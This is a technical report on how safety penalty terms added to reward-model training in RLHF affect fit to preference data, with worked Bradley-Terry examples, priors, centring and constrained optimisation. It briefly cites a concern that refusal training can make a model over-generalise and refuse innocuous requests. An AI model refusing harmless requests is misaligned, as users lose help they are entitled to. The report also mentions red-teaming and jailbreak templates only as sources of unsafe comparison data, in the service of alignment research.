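# Adding Safety Penalties to Reward Models Without Distorting Their Fit to Preference Data

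## How reward models are fitted, and what a penalty term adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer. Developers fit it to human judgements of such outputs, then use its scores to train the AI system, which is called the policy in this setting. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, anything missing from the scores is likely to be missing from its behaviour too.

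Human judgements contain a good deal of information about which answers people like, but often much less about which answers a developer must never allow. One remedy is to add a penalty term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the loss increases when the reward model's scores break a safety requirement. However, this term can also pull the scores away from the judgements they are supposed to summarise.

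### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry loss

Preference data are records of which of two outputs to the same prompt a judge preferred. In an early deep-learning example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The viewer marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declared them incomparable. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs. For language models, the judge compares written answers instead of clips and need not be a person. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had a language model judge each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept only the pairs for which the averaged judgments showed a clear difference.

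To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then looks for scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the resulting loss for a single comparison:

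loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The preference loss is the average of this quantity over the data set.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, and the judge preferred A. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the judge had preferred B, the predicted probability of that choice would have been about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. A model that scores both answers the same has a loss of about 0.69 in either case. The magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer the judge rejected, which is about 0.18 if the judge preferred A and 0.82 if the judge preferred B.

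This calculation depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 0.5, and Lambert states the general rule that adding one constant to every score changes no predicted preference. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons left the position of those rewards "underdetermined".

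The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people judge, since it assumes that a judge almost never errs when the gap in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. Developers were thus using prior beliefs to fit reward models well before the current work on safety penalties.

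### Why comparisons can leave safety out

Harmful outputs are scarce in data from ordinary requests. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from the effort developers make to produce such outputs on purpose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes two ways to make the unsafe half of a safety comparison. One applies jailbreak templates (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The other prompts a model directly, then uses a classifier to pick out the harmful completions. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers asked crowdworkers to try to make the model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming, and kept these comparisons separate from the ones about helpfulness. How scarce harmful outputs are depends on the prompts. In *Safe RLHF* (2023),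 Dai, Pan and colleagues built a set of prompts largely to probe for harm, and the small language model Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to them 53.08% of the time.

The scarcity of comparisons involving harmful answers matters because the preference loss is an average. Suppose one comparison in a thousand involves a harmful answer, and the reward model gets every one of those wrong by the margin in the example above. Its loss on each is 1.70 when it could have been 0.20, which raises the average loss by 0.0015. Correcting these errors would barely lower the loss that training minimizes, and a developer who watches only the average would hardly notice them.

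Judges also weigh helpfulness and harm together in a single verdict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal that mentions the law is safer, but a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, so which one is "better" depends on how the judge weighs the two. Instructions can tell judges how to weigh them, though not always in favour of safety. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The paper also mentions a risk that training for refusals might make the model over-generalise and refuse innocuous requests.

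Dai and colleagues compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking them to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement between crowdworkers was 61.65% on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. The comparison comes from one annotation project and the gains in agreement are modest, but they are in the direction one would expect if people weighed the two criteria differently.

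Asking about harm separately still leaves a gap, because a comparison records which output is better, not whether either is acceptable. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had released. They read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 answers that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined to engage or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful answers whose alternative was worse. The paper's authors did the labelling themselves, and the answers came from models that are several generations old, so the exact shares will not carry over to newer data. Whatever the shares, when both answers are harmful, the Bradley-Terry loss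 depends only on how far the milder one scores above the worse one. It leaves open whether the milder one should score above or below a harmless answer to some other prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not as an absolute measure.

### The penalised objective

A developer who knows something that the comparisons do not carry can write it into the loss:

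total loss = preference loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty grows the more the scores violate a requirement or depart from a prior belief. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the fit to the data. When λ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary reward model, and as λ grows, the comparisons have less influence on the scores.

The simplest penalties apply to the network's own parameters. Christiano and colleagues added an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared parameters, which reflects a general belief that simpler functions are more likely to hold up on new data. They adjusted its weight to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss. He mentions the margin loss of Meta's Llama 2 as an exception. It subtracts a margin from the score gap before applying the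 logistic function, and the size of the margin depends on how strongly the annotators' ratings differed. With a margin of 1.0, a gap of 1.5 is treated as a gap of 0.5. This raises the loss from about 0.20 to 0.47, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

Safety penalties act on the scores of particular outputs. Suppose that answer A in the earlier example, which the judge preferred and which scores 2.0 to B's 0.5, is unsafe, and that unsafe answers should score no higher than zero. The penalty is the amount by which A's score exceeds zero, and its weight λ is 0.3. The total loss is then 0.20 + 0.3 × 2.0, or 0.80. If training can move only A's score, it minimizes the total loss by lowering that score to about 1.35. The predicted probability of the judge's choice falls from 0.82 to 0.70, and A's score is still above the limit. If training can move both scores, it can lower each by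 2.0, which removes the penalty and keeps the gap at 1.5, so the fit to this comparison is unchanged.

Suppose a second requirement is that the safe answer B should score above zero. No pair of scores can satisfy both requirements and also rank A above B, as the judge did. Whether a penalty worsens the fit therefore depends on whether it constrains something that the comparisons do not determine, such as the level of the scores, or something that they do.

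### Three places for a safety requirement

The penalty in this example is part of the reward model's loss, so it affects every score, and changing its weight means retraining the model. This report focuses on penalties of this kind because the requirement and the preference data compete for the same parameters. Requirements can also enter through a separate cost model or the policy's training objective, and both cases show how a weight affects results downstream.

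A cost model scores how harmful an output is and leaves the reward model to score helpfulness. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons of harm together with a label, safe or unsafe, for each single answer. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(c(worse) − c(milder)) − log σ(s(worse) × c(worse)) − log σ(s(milder) × c(milder)),

where c is the cost, "worse" is the answer that the judge found more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The opening term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The label terms have the same form as comparisons between each answer and an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. They supply what pure comparisons lack, a fixed point on the scale: adding 10 to every cost would now make the loss on every safe answer very large. Seen this way, the cost model is itself a case of the penalised objective,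 a preference loss plus safety terms with a weight of one.

Other developers separate the two models more completely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the helpfulness model was trained on general comparisons, and the safety model on adversarial prompts that expert annotators had judged for violations. Guo and colleagues trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs and a safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe rather than compared with another. They then assigned each general query to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and the corresponding model scored the policy's answer. No weight balances the two scores within an answer, so the balance between helpfulness and safety must depend largely on the mix of queries.

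When both scores apply to the same answer, the weight appears in the policy's objective. *BSO* (2026), a paper on training policies for safety, defines the combined reward as r − C × s, where r is the helpfulness score, s is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, and C is the weight. Another term in the objective, with coefficient β, keeps the policy close to the model from which training started. Under the best policy for this objective, the odds of an unsafe output against a safe one are e^(−C/β) times what they would be if the same training had no safety term. With β at 0.1 and C at 0.5, the odds are about 150 times lower, and they approach zero as C grows without limit. C may be constant, or training may adjust a weight like this as it goes, as Dai and colleagues did with a Lagrange multiplier. Neither approach changes the reward model's scores, so a badly chosen weight at this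 stage can harm the policy but cannot distort the reward model's fit.

### What counts as distortion

To say that a penalty distorts the fit, one needs something to compare with. The natural reference is the same reward model, with the same architecture, training data and settings, trained without the penalty. Distortion is then the difference between the two models on held-out data, here comparisons that neither model saw in training, in any of three measures:

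- **Held-out loss** is the average Bradley-Terry loss on those comparisons, without the penalty.
- **Accuracy** is the share of comparisons in which the preferred output gets the higher score.
- **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Among pairs where a well-calibrated model predicts an 80% chance for one output, judges prefer that output about 80% of the time.

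A penalty can worsen the loss without changing accuracy. If it halved every score gap, each pair would keep its ranking and accuracy would stay the same, but the gap of 1.5 in the worked example would become 0.75, the predicted probability would drop from 0.82 to 0.68, and the loss on that comparison would nearly double, to 0.39. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor check, and calibration needs its own test. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that in most categories pairs each prompt with four candidate answers, one of which is correct. The paper treats the scores as a prediction of which answer that is.

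A penalty can also improve a reward model's fit. An L2 penalty is meant to lower the loss on unseen comparisons, and a safety penalty may do the same if it supplies information that a small data set lacked. A worse fit, in turn, is not always a mistake. Held-out comparisons usually come from the same judges as the training data, under the same instructions. If those judges put helpfulness first, a penalised model that ranks the refusal above the guide for would-be killers will count as wrong on that pair, although it does what the developer wanted. It therefore makes sense to measure distortion separately on comparisons where safety plays no part, since a loss of fit there can't be justified on safety grounds.

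## Theory: what a penalty does to the fit

The mathematics of the loss shows which penalties leave the predicted preferences unchanged and how far the others move them. This is easiest to calculate when training can set each answer's score independently. In a real reward model, one neural network computes all the scores, so changing one usually changes others, and some penalties that would leave the predicted preferences unchanged with independent scores now alter them.

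### A penalty as a prior belief

Suppose a developer believes, before seeing any comparisons, that most answers have scores near zero and that extreme scores are rare. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s can express this belief, which statisticians call a prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the data:

P(scores given data) ∝ P(data given scores) × P(scores).

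Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. P(data given scores) becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, added up over all comparisons. P(scores) becomes r² / (2s²) for each answer, plus a constant that has no influence on where the minimum lies. The most probable scores are therefore the ones that minimise

summed preference loss + λ × sum of squared scores, where λ = 1 / (2s²).

A firm belief has a small standard deviation, so it gives a large penalty weight λ. A standard deviation of 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and one of 5 to λ = 0.02. Statisticians call the squared penalty ridge regularisation. Glickman (2026) states the same equivalence between penalty and prior belief for Bradley-Terry models in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*.

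Other penalties can also be read as beliefs about scores. A penalty on the amount by which an unsafe answer's score exceeds zero corresponds to a belief that all scores below zero are equally plausible and that scores above zero become exponentially less likely as they rise. This justifies the penalty as an aid to prediction only if the belief is true of the judges. If the judges like some unsafe answers, the penalty reflects what the developer wants, and collecting more comparisons will not bring the judges' preferences into agreement with the developer's.

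### One pair of answers, with A preferred 80% of the time

Suppose judges compare answers A and B many times and prefer A in 80% of the comparisons. Writing d for the gap rA − rB, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.8. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where the predicted preference equals the recorded 80%. This happens at d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386.

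Now add the penalty m(rA² + rB²), where m is its weight relative to the average loss. For a given gap, the sum of squares is smallest when the scores lie equally far above and below zero, at d/2 and −d/2, and it then equals d²/2. The penalty therefore adds m·d to the slope, and the best gap solves

σ(d) − 0.8 + m·d = 0.

With a penalty weight of m = 0.01, the gap is about 1.31 and the predicted preference is about 79%. With m = 0.1, the gap is about 0.90 and the predicted preference is about 71%. Any positive weight moves the gap away from 1.386, because the preference loss has zero slope there and the penalty has a nonzero slope.

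A small weight still worsens the fit very little. The preference loss, excluding the penalty, is 0.5004 at the unpenalised gap, 0.5009 with m = 0.01 and 0.5214 with m = 0.1. The loss curve is almost flat near its minimum, so the loss rises roughly with the square of the shift in the gap. This holds for any smooth penalty, which helps explain why a developer can often add a light one and see hardly any change in the loss.

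Whether the shift does harm depends on how many comparisons produced the 80%. Summed over n comparisons of A and B, the penalty has weight λ = n·m, which corresponds to a prior with standard deviation 1/√(2nm). If A won four comparisons out of five, m = 0.01 gives a weak prior, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The penalty moves the gap by 0.08, while the statistical uncertainty about the gap is around 1.1. If A won 8,000 out of 10,000, the same m gives a prior with a standard deviation of 0.07, which amounts to near-certainty that both scores are almost zero. The gap still moves by 0.08, but its uncertainty is now only about 0.025, so the penalty overrides good evidence. To keep the prior constant, a developer has to lower m as comparisons of the same pair accumulate.

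In most preference data sets, however, judges compare each pair only once. If the penalty is an average over those same pairs, λ equals m no matter how large the data set is. A weight of 0.01 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7, which rules out very little.

### Artificial wins and losses

A standard deviation is hard to judge by intuition, and Glickman offers a more concrete way to think about the weight. His paper uses the language of sport. It adds a "phantom" player whose strength is fixed at zero, and credits every real player with ρ wins and ρ losses against it, where ρ may be a fraction. A player who wins half of such games looks like a player of strength zero, so the artificial results draw all strengths towards zero. In the loss, they add

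−ρ [log σ(r) + log σ(−r)]

for each player. For scores near zero this is close to a constant plus ρr²/4. A ridge penalty with weight λ therefore acts much like a phantom opponent with ρ = 4λ, or in other words the ridge weight is about a quarter of the phantom weight.

In the 80% example with 100 comparisons, m = 0.01 gives λ = 1 and ρ = 4. Each answer receives four wins and four losses against the phantom, which adds 16 artificial results to the data. Replacing the squared penalty with these results gives a best gap of 1.31, the same as before to two decimals. With m = 0.1, each answer receives 40 wins and 40 losses, so the 160 artificial results outnumber the real ones, and the gap is again 0.90. A developer can therefore choose the penalty weight by deciding how many artificial results she is willing to mix into the data.

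The two penalties diverge at extreme scores because the squared penalty grows ever more steeply, while the phantom penalty becomes almost a straight line. Measured from their lowest points, the squared penalty is 1.00ρ and the phantom penalty is 0.87ρ at a score of 2. At a score of 10 they are 25ρ and 8.6ρ, and the squared penalty pulls the score back about five times as hard. This matters when a developer wants some answers to score very low, because the squared penalty pulls hardest on those scores, while the phantom penalty's pull never exceeds ρ.

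Glickman also describes artificial games between the real players, with δ wins in each direction for every pair. Here the developer can set the strength by answering a single question. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known, how likely is A to win again? For an answer of q, the formula is

q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ).

An answer of 99% requires δ = 1/98, and 75% requires δ = 0.5. The question suits preference data because each pair usually has only one recorded verdict.

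Glickman tested the methods on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. After he tuned the weights of the two kinds of artificial game, both gave team strengths very close to those from ridge regularisation. Each baseball team plays about 162 games, so the prior has little influence on its estimated strength. When an answer appears in only one comparison, the prior influences its score much more, and the choice between penalties should matter more.

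### Penalties that settle what the data leave open

If the penalty in the 80% example uses the squared sum, m(rA + rB)², instead of the squared scores, the predicted preference stays at 80% whether m is 0.01 or 1,000. The preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and this penalty depends only on their sum. Training can therefore set the sum to zero, with scores of 0.693 and −0.693, and keep the difference at 1.386.

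An identity shows how this relates to the earlier penalty:

rA² + rB² = ½(rA + rB)² + ½(rA − rB)².

Half of a penalty on squared scores fixes their common level, which does not affect the fit. The other half narrows the gap between them, which causes all the loss of fit. A developer who only wants to stop the scores from drifting can drop the half that narrows the gap.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use the squared sum for this purpose. Judges compare only answers to the same prompt, so the data leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt. The researchers wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores for an answer, but the median is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary constant for a prompt. They therefore added the squared sum of each pair's scores to the training objective with a small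 weight. This is known as centring. Labels on single answers, such as toxicity ratings or the safety labels of Dai and colleagues, make the term unnecessary because they already fix the level of the scores.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trains a set of small reward networks and uses the spread of their scores to decide which answers to send for judgement. It centres the scores with a weight of 0.01, so that the spread reflects real uncertainty instead of arbitrary offsets.

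For free scores, a penalty leaves the fit to the training data intact if at least one of the best-fitting sets of scores also minimises the penalty. Training can then minimise both parts of the objective at once, whatever the penalty's weight. If no best-fitting set minimises the penalty, a smooth penalty shifts the fit at any positive weight, and the developer has to decide how much of a shift to accept.

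Centring itself can break this rule when an answer appears in more than one pair. Suppose judges prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons and B to C in 80%. The best-fitting scores place A 1.386 above B, and B 1.386 above C. If B is at zero, the scores of A and B add to 1.386, and those of B and C to −1.386. Moving all three scores up or down cannot bring both sums to zero, so the penalty narrows the gaps instead. With a weight of 0.01, each gap falls to about 1.24 and each predicted preference falls from 80% to 78%. That is a larger shift than squared scores caused at the same weight in the two-answer example. Centring the average score of all the answers to a prompt would avoid the problem, as does collecting only one pair for each prompt, which Melikidze and colleagues do.

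Preference data do not fully determine a reward model's scores, even apart from their overall level. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of the same kind, accuracy hardly varied, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points on the summarisation and helpfulness tasks. The researchers then used each model to pick the best of 16 new answers to a prompt. Two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Arbitrary constants cannot explain this, because adding a constant to all 16 scores does not change which one is highest.

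A penalty that acts on outputs unlike those in the comparisons might therefore lower the scores of a whole class of harmful answers without visibly changing held-out loss. If it also lowered the scores of many harmless answers of a kind the data do not contain, held-out comparisons would not show that either.

### When the data set no limit on the scores

If judges prefer A to B every time, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as the gap d grows, without reaching a minimum. It is about 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Glickman gives the example of a player who has beaten an opponent five times in a row. The best-fitting probability of a win is 1 and the best-fitting gap is infinite, although five games are far too few to rule out a defeat in the sixth. He cites Ford's 1957 condition for finite estimates to exist, which requires every group of players to have at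 least one win and one loss against players outside the group.

If each answer's score could be set freely, preference data would almost never meet this condition, because most answers appear in only one comparison, which they either win or lose. A neural network cannot set each answer's score independently, so fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse, and this can keep the gaps finite. But a network large enough to rank every training pair correctly can lower its loss further just by scaling up all its scores. The size of the gaps then depends partly on how many steps developers train it for before stopping.

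The scale of the reward scores affects safety during policy training. If the policy's objective subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an output is unsafe, doubling the reward scores halves the penalty's relative weight.

A squared-score penalty removes the problem. With m = 0.01 and a judge who always prefers A, the best gap is about 3.36 and the predicted preference is about 97%. This fits the training data slightly worse, with a loss of 0.034, while the unpenalised model's loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. But it probably fits new comparisons better. If a judge prefers B once, the penalised model has a loss of about 3.4 on that comparison, while an unpenalised model with a gap of 20 has a loss of 20.

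Subtracting a margin from the gap, as Meta did for Llama 2, only moves the loss curve sideways, so larger gaps still lower the loss. Replacing the verdict "A is better" with a probability does limit the gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigns 95% to the strongest preferences and 65% to the weakest. The loss is then lowest at gaps of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62.

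Afsharrad and colleagues object to developers picking these numbers by hand and propose learning them instead. Annotators grade each preference, for example as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Thresholds divide the range of score gaps into intervals, and the interval containing a pair's gap determines the predicted grade. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together. The researchers prove that once every training pair falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the factor grows. The loss then has no finite optimum, so they add a penalty on the sum of the squared thresholds.

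The penalty stops the thresholds from growing, and for the middle grades it also limits the gaps, since a gap that is too large crosses into the next grade. The highest grade has a threshold below it but none above, so for pairs in that grade a larger gap still lowers the loss. The paper's conclusion that a finite optimum is now guaranteed therefore seems too strong, at least for free scores. Keeping those gaps finite would require a penalty on the scores as well.

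The experiments do show much smaller errors. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a public set of graded comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average score margin of 3.83 and by as much as 20, which amounts to near-certainty in the wrong answer. The model with learned thresholds made 282 errors, which averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 2.5. The lower error count is convincing evidence of a better model, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret because the penalised thresholds change the scale of the scores. A model whose scores were all smaller would make smaller errors even if it ranked answers no better. The new model was also trained on the grades, which the ordinary one did not use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

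*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) places the prior on the probability of a preference instead of on the scores. Its model takes a few example comparisons along with the pair to judge, and outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer. The mean is the Bradley-Terry probability, and a second output sets how narrow the distribution is. The loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the uniform distribution, under which every probability is equally likely.

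They prove that the loss for a single comparison has exactly one optimum, and that it is finite. With a uniform prior, the best predicted preference is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

The penalized fit is equivalent to counting one artificial win for each side from the prior and 1/λ wins for the chosen answer from the data. The best prediction that the chosen answer wins is then (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ), which is 67% for λ = 1 and 92% for λ = 0.1, where the reward gap is 2.40. Multiplying top and bottom by λ gives (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ), which is Glickman's formula for a single observed win with δ = λ, although the two papers have different starting points.

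Hong and colleagues divide λ by the number of examples, so the limit loosens as the model receives more of them. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, the best prediction is 99.4% and the gap between the scores is about 5.1. The optimum is still finite, but the limit no longer restrains the scores very much.

They also tested the model without the penalty. They reversed the verdicts in some share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of held-out pairs. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.26 for a model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same kind of input and 0.25 for the new model without its penalty. A constant penalty reduced it to 0.14, and one that weakened with the number of examples reduced it to 0.10. With four examples the gains were smaller, and the weakening penalty barely improved on the ordinary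 loss (0.24 against 0.25). Most of the improvement evidently comes from the penalty, not from the Beta distribution alone. The test supports the theorem only indirectly, because it measures how well a model adapts to its examples, not whether its predicted probabilities match the frequency of judges' choices.

### Why a harmless penalty can still move predictions

The proof by Hong and colleagues assumes that the predicted preference and its certainty can be set freely for each comparison. The argument that centring does not worsen the fit similarly assumes that the model can shift the scores for one prompt without changing anything else. This may not be possible in a network that shares its parameters across prompts.

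A deliberately crude reward model shows what can go wrong. Suppose it scores every answer by length alone, as

r = w × (length in hundreds of words) + b,

with one w and one b for all prompts. For a short factual question, judges compare answers of 200 and 100 words. For an essay question, they compare answers of 600 and 500 words. In both cases they prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. The gap is w for either pair, so the best fit is w = 1.386, and b can take any value.

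When the penalty centres both pairs, it pushes each pair's scores to sum to zero. The sums are 3w + 2b for the factual question and 11w + 2b for the essay. No single value of b makes both zero, and the best compromise leaves them at −4w and 4w. Only a smaller w can reduce the penalty further. With a penalty weight of 0.01, w falls to about 0.53, and the predicted preference for the longer answer drops from 80% to 63% on both prompts. This distorts the fit more than penalising squared scores did in the two-answer example, even though that penalty had ten times the weight and this one was meant to fix only the level of the scores.

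If the model had a separate constant for each prompt, the penalty would again not worsen the fit. A large neural network lies somewhere between these two cases. It processes the whole prompt, so it can in principle learn a suitable offset for each one, but it has to learn that offset with parameters that also determine the gaps. How much this worsens the fit depends on the network and the data.

Shared parameters are also why safety penalties are useful at all. A developer can penalise only the unsafe answers already identified, and relies on the network to lower the scores of similar, unlabelled answers. For the same reason, the penalty can lower the scores of harmless answers that resemble the unsafe ones, such as a medical answer that mentions a lethal dose.

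Penalties on the parameters affect every prediction from the start. The L2 penalty, often called weight decay, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, just as the squared-score penalty does for scores. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), a paper on training a language model to score answers as well as write them, argues that this prior is poor for a network pretrained on large amounts of text, because the network's useful parameters are not near zero and pulling them there can help erase earlier abilities. The paper instead penalises the distance from the parameters the model had before this training. This amounts to a belief that the existing model is roughly right and that learning to score answers should change it as little as possible.

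## Theory: a fixed weight compared with a stated safety limit

The safety penalties described so far have a fixed weight. The developer picks a number, trains the model, and finds out afterwards how far the scores of unsafe answers have fallen. She could instead set a limit on those scores and have the training procedure adjust the weight to meet it. The two approaches produce the same model under certain conditions, which neural networks often don't meet.

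### Two ways to write the requirement

Let f be the preference loss and g a quantity that the developer wants to keep low, such as the average score of unsafe answers. The penalised problem is

minimise f + c × g,

where c is a fixed weight. The constrained problem is

minimise f subject to g ≤ ε,

where ε is the constraint level. From here on, λ stands only for a weight that training itself adjusts. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should start from the constrained problem whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

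The unsafe answer A from the first worked example shows how a fixed weight relates to a stated limit. The judge preferred A to the safe answer B. Suppose B's score stays at 0.5, training can move only A's score a, and the limit is a ≤ 0. The preference loss, −log σ(a − 0.5), falls as a rises, so the constrained solution is the highest score the limit allows, a = 0. The penalised objective, −log σ(a − 0.5) + c × a, is lowest where σ(0.5 − a) = c, which gives a = 0 only when c = σ(0.5), or about 0.62. As before, a weight of 0.3 leaves the score at 1.35, above the limit. A weight of 0.8 lowers it to −0.89, which worsens the fit even though a score of 0 would already meet the limit. At a weight of 1 or more, the objective has no minimum, and the score falls for as long as training continues.

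Mathematicians call this weight the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. It measures how quickly the preference loss falls as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.06, or roughly 0.62 times the change. The multiplier depends on everything else in the problem. If B's score were 0 instead of 0.5, the multiplier would be 0.5, and a developer who wanted the same limit would need a different weight.

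Ramirez and colleagues prove that the multiplier always works as a fixed weight when the problem is convex. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If f and g are both convex, the constrained solution lies inside the permitted range of x, and a multiplier exists there, then that solution also minimises the penalised objective. It is the only minimiser if f is strictly convex (its graph has no straight stretches). The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores, so the proof covers the example with A and B. However, training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and the loss is generally not convex in those parameters.

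### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues show what can go wrong with a problem in one variable, which they adapt from Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε,

with ε between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x that the limit permits, arcsin ε. With ε = 0.5, that is π/6, where cos x is 0.866. The Lagrange multiplier is ε / √(1 − ε²), or 0.577.

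The penalised objective is cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative for every weight, so the objective is concave and its minimum is always at one of the ends of the range. The objective equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. With any weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With any weight above 1, it is at 0, where the constraint is slack and cos x is at its largest. At exactly 1 the two ends tie. No weight puts the minimum at π/6, the solution to the constrained problem. Setting c to the multiplier makes the slope zero at π/6, but because the objective is concave, that point is its maximum.

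The shape of the trade-off explains this. Plotting sin x against cos x gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards from the origin until it touches the curve, and it always touches an end first. In general, a fixed weight can reach only trade-offs on the curve's convex envelope, so it misses any stretch that bulges away from the origin.

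The example proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show how common they are in reward models. A developer can't easily check for them either. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, finding out whether the curve bulges near the chosen limit would require knowing the curve there, which would mean having already solved the constrained problem.

### Penalising only the violation

The criticism applies to penalties on g itself. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which g exceeds its limit. The cosine problem shows how much difference this makes. With ε = 0.5, the rectified objective is

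cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5).

Up to π/6 the penalty is zero and cos x is falling, so the lowest value on that stretch is 0.866, at π/6. Beyond π/6 the graph is concave again, so only its far end can be lower. The value there is 0.5c, which exceeds 0.866 when c is greater than √3 (about 1.73), so every weight above √3 recovers the constrained solution.

| Objective | x = 0 | x = π/6 | x = π/2 | Minimum at |
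|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos x + 0.577 sin x | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.58 | π/2 |
| cos x + 2 sin x | 1.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 0 |
| cos x + 0.577 max(0, sin x − 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.29 | π/2 |
| cos x + 2 max(0, sin x − 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | π/6 |

The required weight, 1.73, is three times the Lagrange multiplier, 0.577. A weight just above 0.577 makes π/6 a local minimum, but the far end is lower until the weight passes 1.73.

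Training may not reach the correct minimum, because gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. Beyond π/6, the loss rises to a peak where tan x = c, then falls toward π/2. With c = 2, a run that starts above x = 1.11 therefore ends at π/2. Raising the weight moves the peak closer to π/2 but never removes the descent beyond it, because sin x is flat at π/2 and the penalty's gradient there is zero.

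The rectified penalty is also useful in convex problems. In the example with A and B, any weight above 0.62 brings A's score to exactly zero and no lower, so the developer doesn't have to find one exact weight. Squaring the violation loses this property because a squared penalty has zero slope at the limit. A's score is then about 0.28 at a weight of 1 and 0.03 at a weight of 10, and no finite weight brings it to zero.

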